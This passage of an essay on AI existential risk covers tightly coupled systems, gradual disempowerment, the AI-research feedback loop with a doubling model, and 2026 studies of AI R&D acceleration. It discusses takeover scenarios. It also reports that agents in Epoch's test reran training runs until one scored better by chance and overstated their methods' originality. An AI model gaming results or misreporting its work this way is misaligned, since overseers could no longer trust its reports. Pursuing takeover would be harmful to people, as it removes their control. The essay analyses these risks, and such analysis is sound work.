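| Off switch | People or automatic safeguards could stop the trading or disconnect the computers | Nobody can stop the program, or stopping it would do as much harm as letting it run |
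| Control of weapons | Programs could affect only money, data and the operations that depended on them | Programs can launch weapons without a person's approval |

In a tightly coupled system, each part depends on the others, and there is little time or spare capacity to respond to a failure. In his survey of the risks from narrow AI, Ngo notes that if one AI system ran the electricity grid or the internet for efficiency, a single bug could do enormous damage. He expects normal precautions to deal with this, since the danger is easy to foresee and people already distrust AI.

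Knight gives some reason to be less confident. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market. It fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Regulators did better, but only after the flash crash had shown them where a pause in trading was needed. They then introduced a five-minute pause for any share on a growing list if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

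An off switch is also less useful when people depend on the system. Maersk could disconnect its network because ships can wait and staff can take orders on paper, but a city can't go without electricity for two months while engineers rebuild the computers that control the grid.

Weapons are the most direct way to cause ten million deaths, as in the story of the warning system that mistook balloons for missiles. If two nuclear powers each connected such a system to their missiles, a false alarm in one country would cause a launch, which the other country's system would correctly detect and respond to. Each system would react to the other by a simple rule, as the trading programs did in 2010, but the launches could not be cancelled afterwards as some of the trades were. In the Iran war, people still approved the strikes, though often in a hurry.

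The nuclear example is an exception to the agency view, but it gives the narrow-skill view little support because the danger comes from the program's access to weapons rather than its skill. People can prevent this danger by not connecting such programs to weapons.

### The slow version

Fast failures are easy to notice, but *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slower one that might not be. In his scenario, society gets much better at pursuing goals it can measure than goals it can't, because machine learning works best on measurable ones. For example, a city could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. This might make the streets safer at first, but later the system might reduce the number further by discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

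People would notice some of these problems and improve the measures. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the systems become too complicated for people to correct by their own reasoning. People would then need AI to find the problems, and would have to train that AI on something measurable too. Companies would report record profits and citizens would say they were satisfied, but people would gradually lose their ability to steer society.

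Christiano's scenario sounds like the same mechanism as an engagement-ranked feed, and Ngo originally included it in his survey of risks from narrow, non-agentic AI. Ngo removed that section after Christiano said he hadn't meant the scenario to be about such systems, so the scenario isn't evidence that Christiano thinks simple tools could cause an existential catastrophe. The second half of Christiano's essay is much closer to the agency view. It describes AI systems that actively seek influence and might take control after some of them fail at the same time, for instance during a war.

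*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could slowly lose control without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions lose less by neglecting people's interests. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated, as is already true of some governments that rely on oil revenue.

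The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their money to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to replace more workers. Grey and Segerie say that systemic risks "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". Each decision to use AI might be reasonable for the person making it, and testing each system separately would reveal nothing wrong.

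Kulveit and colleagues' argument seriously challenges the claim that existential catastrophe requires an AI with harmful goals. It gives little support to the narrow-skill view, because a few specialised tools couldn't replace people throughout the economy and government. The argument requires AI that is competent at most human work, even if it never pursues a goal beyond its assigned tasks.

The argument also depends on people failing to respond over many years. For much of that time they would still have votes, property and courts, and they could use AI to see what was happening. Permanent disempowerment is therefore less likely than it might seem from the argument's individual steps. The main obstacle to responding is competition. A company or country that kept people in their jobs could fall behind one that replaced them, so although any one organisation could switch off its AI, it might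 not survive doing so alone.

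## AI research skill as a route to general agents

Extinction and a permanent loss of human control both seem to require AI that is broadly competent, and that probably also makes plans and understands power. A tool with one superhuman skill has none of these properties, but if that skill is AI research, the tool could help people build a system that has all of them.

A program that can't hack, persuade anyone or run a business could still produce a general agent if it designs and trains AI models better than any human team. This is because a model's range of skills comes mostly from its training data, not from its designers' own skills. Today's leading models can translate Hungarian and discuss rare diseases, although most of the engineers who built them can do neither.

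If a program with only narrow skill in AI research led to the first general agent, the two camps would disagree less about the outcome than about when the danger began. Supporters of the agency view would date it from the first general agent, and supporters of the narrow-skill view from the research program that made the agent possible. This matters to regulators because a law that covered only general agents might leave very little time to act.

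People would still choose what the program builds. They could ask for better protein predictors, or for a system that doesn't pursue goals, such as Scientist AI. The program could also improve tools for hacking or virus design, which would make misuse more dangerous without any general agent.

### How the loop works

Bostrom put AI research skill first on his list of superpowers, under the name intelligence amplification. Each improvement in this skill could speed up the next. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code and tries it on small models. If it works, the company uses it in its next large model. If that model is better at research, the next round goes faster. Some improvements also reduce the computing power a model needs, so the company can get more research labour by running more copies on the same computers. Many separate tools could share this work,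 as Drexler expected, or one model could do it all.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish this software loop from two others, one in which AI helps design better chips and one in which it helps produce more of them. The software loop could be the fastest because it doesn't require building a factory.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the best-known account of where the loop might lead. In it, a fictional company focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. During 2027 its systems overtake human programmers and then human researchers, and each generation helps build the next. The later systems no longer have the goals their developers intended. In one ending the company slows down in time to correct this, and in the other AI eventually kills almost everyone. The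 scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it isn't evidence that the loop would run that fast.

### Whether each improvement would come faster than the last

As the loop runs, the company gets more research labour, but the easy improvements run out, so each further one takes more work. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which effect would be stronger once AI can do all of the research.

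Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be all the research anyone has done so far. The number r is how many times A doubles when R doubles once:

A ∝ R^r

Suppose the company's stock of chips stays the same. When efficiency doubles, it can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so there is 2^(1/r) times as much work to do. Each doubling therefore takes

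2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
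| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.8 years | 18 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether governments would have less than two years to prepare for an upheaval or most of two decades.

Eth and Davidson conclude from the record of past research on algorithms that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means that r could exceed 1. That record comes from human researchers whose computing power kept growing, so it is an uncertain guide to what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Even if r exceeds 1, progress need not accelerate forever. Davidson and Houlden's later, more detailed model also accounts for limits to software efficiency and for the fact that a thousand researchers working in parallel achieve less than a thousand times as much as one.

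The main objection is that research needs computing power as well as labour. Training a large model takes months regardless of the number of researchers, and a million AI researchers would be little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. If the number of experiments stays fixed, twice as much labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, this factor is 1.26, so progress slows down. Progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

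Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around this. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company might run twice as many on the same chips each time efficiency doubled. That would bring the ratio back to 0.89. Much then depends on whether experiments on small models reliably show what will work in large ones. If researchers have to test their ideas on full-size models, and those models keep growing, the shortage of chips will slow their progress.

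### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The model describes a world in which AI does all the research, which hasn't happened yet. But AI already does enough research to noticeably speed up progress, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's team spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

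The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind some of the main conclusions.

If AI has really doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so doubling it through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or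 about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that labour has sped up tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

A tenfold speed-up in research is hard to reconcile with the common belief that AI does the routine work and people supply the judgment. If people still do their part at the old speed, research can go ten times as fast only if that part used to take no more than a tenth of their time. So either choosing and judging ideas takes researchers surprisingly little time, or AI already does much of that too, or the true speed-up is well below ten.

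Many forecasters expected a smaller speed-up than METR measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and puts METR's result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also reports that Christiano, who described a slow loss of human control in 2019, now thinks AI might take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause. That forecast goes well beyond what METR measured, because faster progress on well-defined tasks doesn't by itself show that AI would want to take over or could do it.

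METR's own judgments about danger are more moderate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Based on what it knew in September, METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

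### What AI can do without human researchers

Tests of AI working alone have had less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their work with a recent human method that the models had never seen, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

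Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they described their methods as more original and useful than they were. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training but still didn't match it, so having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

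The inflated results also matter for safety, because if AI researchers tested the next generation of models in the same way, they could make a dangerous model look safe without planning to deceive anyone.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a less well-defined task. Each agent got the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference.

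The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their research was much worse. The researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When an AI reviewer repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

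Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have long been sceptical about explosive AI progress, were also on the team. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way in a second test, and the scores weren't close. In a separate November test of 25 research challenges, five models all fell below the target when they had to design their own experiments and measures of success, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

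AI does far better when it can quickly tell whether something works. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3x speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview averaged 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Mathematics offers the same kind of feedback, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Ngo had used as an example of a problem that human intelligence is badly suited to.

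| Task | How easily can AI check its work? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Within minutes or hours | Far better than skilled people |
| Proving theorems | Line by line, once the proof is formal | Solved famous open problems |
| Engineering for a research project | The program runs or it doesn't | Completed without help |
| Inventing a training method | With a score, but each test is slow and expensive | At most 15% of the human gain |
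| Answering an open research question | Only by judgment | Both papers rejected |

The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that being able to measure success wasn't enough. Epoch AI's task had a clear score, but the agents also had to decide which expensive experiments were worth running.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more research

Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

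Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code is much less valuable than eight times as much research, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. When code takes less effort to write, people write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, and many of these are less useful. Researchers also spend time reading, thinking and discussing results, so faster coding alone can speed up their work only by a limited amount.

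Anthropic has since started to measure who directs the work, not just who writes the code. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so people still lead most of it.

Small trials are a better measure than either figure, because they compare people doing the same job. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an AI model, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The trial was a pilot with a single, easily checked task.

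Tests like this may not stay useful for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In 2022, the best models succeeded at least half the time on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. By spring 2026, they did so on tasks of about 12 hours, according to METR figures in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Testing an AI on work that takes a person a month is slow and expensive, because testers also have to measure how well people do it.

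### Whether AI research is a narrow skill

All of this evidence comes from general models. The narrow-skill argument depends on a system that is good at AI research but not much else, and it isn't clear that anyone could build one.

A program could be good at every part of AI research without being able to do unrelated jobs. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, but a surgeon's job also has dozens of parts, and being good at all of them doesn't qualify anyone to fly a plane. The program would need to know a lot about statistics, software and chips, but could do without law, history or cookery. To judge whether a new model gave good legal advice, it could use test questions written by lawyers.

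Planning is harder to leave out of an AI researcher. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed largely because they gave up on ambitious ideas too soon and didn't start again when an approach was going badly. A system without these faults would pursue a distant goal for weeks and find ways around setbacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of work makes an AI more driven. A complete AI researcher would therefore probably be a narrow agent, like Stockfish, rather than a narrow tool, like AlphaFold.

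An AI system that does AI research would differ from Stockfish because it would study systems like itself. To do the job well, it would have to understand how training changes a model's behaviour, how developers test for faults, and what they do with models that fail. This knowledge is a large part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A hacking program or a virus-design tool could be superhuman without it. Apart from strategising, AI research may be the skill on Bostrom's list that is hardest to separate from the properties that make an agent dangerous.

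The best counterargument is that progress may not require much judgment. A program could make thousands of small changes to a training method, measure each one, and keep those that help. It would need a score to improve and enough computing power, but no understanding of why anyone wanted a better model. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much on incremental changes like these. If most of it comes from incremental changes, a narrow optimiser could improve AI systems a great deal while people chose the targets.

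AI systems might also learn research judgment through practice. The AI reviewers in the same study rejected the agents' weak papers and noticed many of the flaws that the human experts did. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a training score. The study doesn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected them. BeInCrypto reports some evidence that models' judgment is improving. Anthropic showed models the moment before a researcher made a mistake, and Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for an earlier model. But Anthropic deliberately picked such moments, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general.

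Companies currently have no reason to build a separate narrow AI researcher, because the general agents they already sell can write the code and run the experiments. Since general agents exist, AI research skill matters more as a way to make much more capable agents than as a way to get from narrow tools to the first general ones.

### Research or the wider economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study AI's economic effects, expect AI to transform the world mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and they doubt that automating research is the most important step. Better AI has depended on ever more chips, electricity and data. A company can't get these through research alone, because they also require factories, power stations and customers, which depend on millions of people in other jobs. On this view, a superhuman AI researcher would soon run short of computing power,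 and highly capable general agents would come from a long process of AI taking over many kinds of work.

This would give people more time to notice problems and respond. It would also make the narrow-skill view less relevant to existential catastrophe, since no single skill would cause the decisive change. METR's finding counts somewhat against Erdil and Besiroglu, because faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But the finding covers only one year, during which Anthropic was still adding chips.

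A single doubling in the pace of AI progress could be a large one-time boost from AI assistance to researchers, or the start of a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. After a one-time boost, progress should settle at about twice its old rate during 2027, or slow down as computing power runs short. If the loop is compounding, the pace should double again, and sooner than it did the first time.
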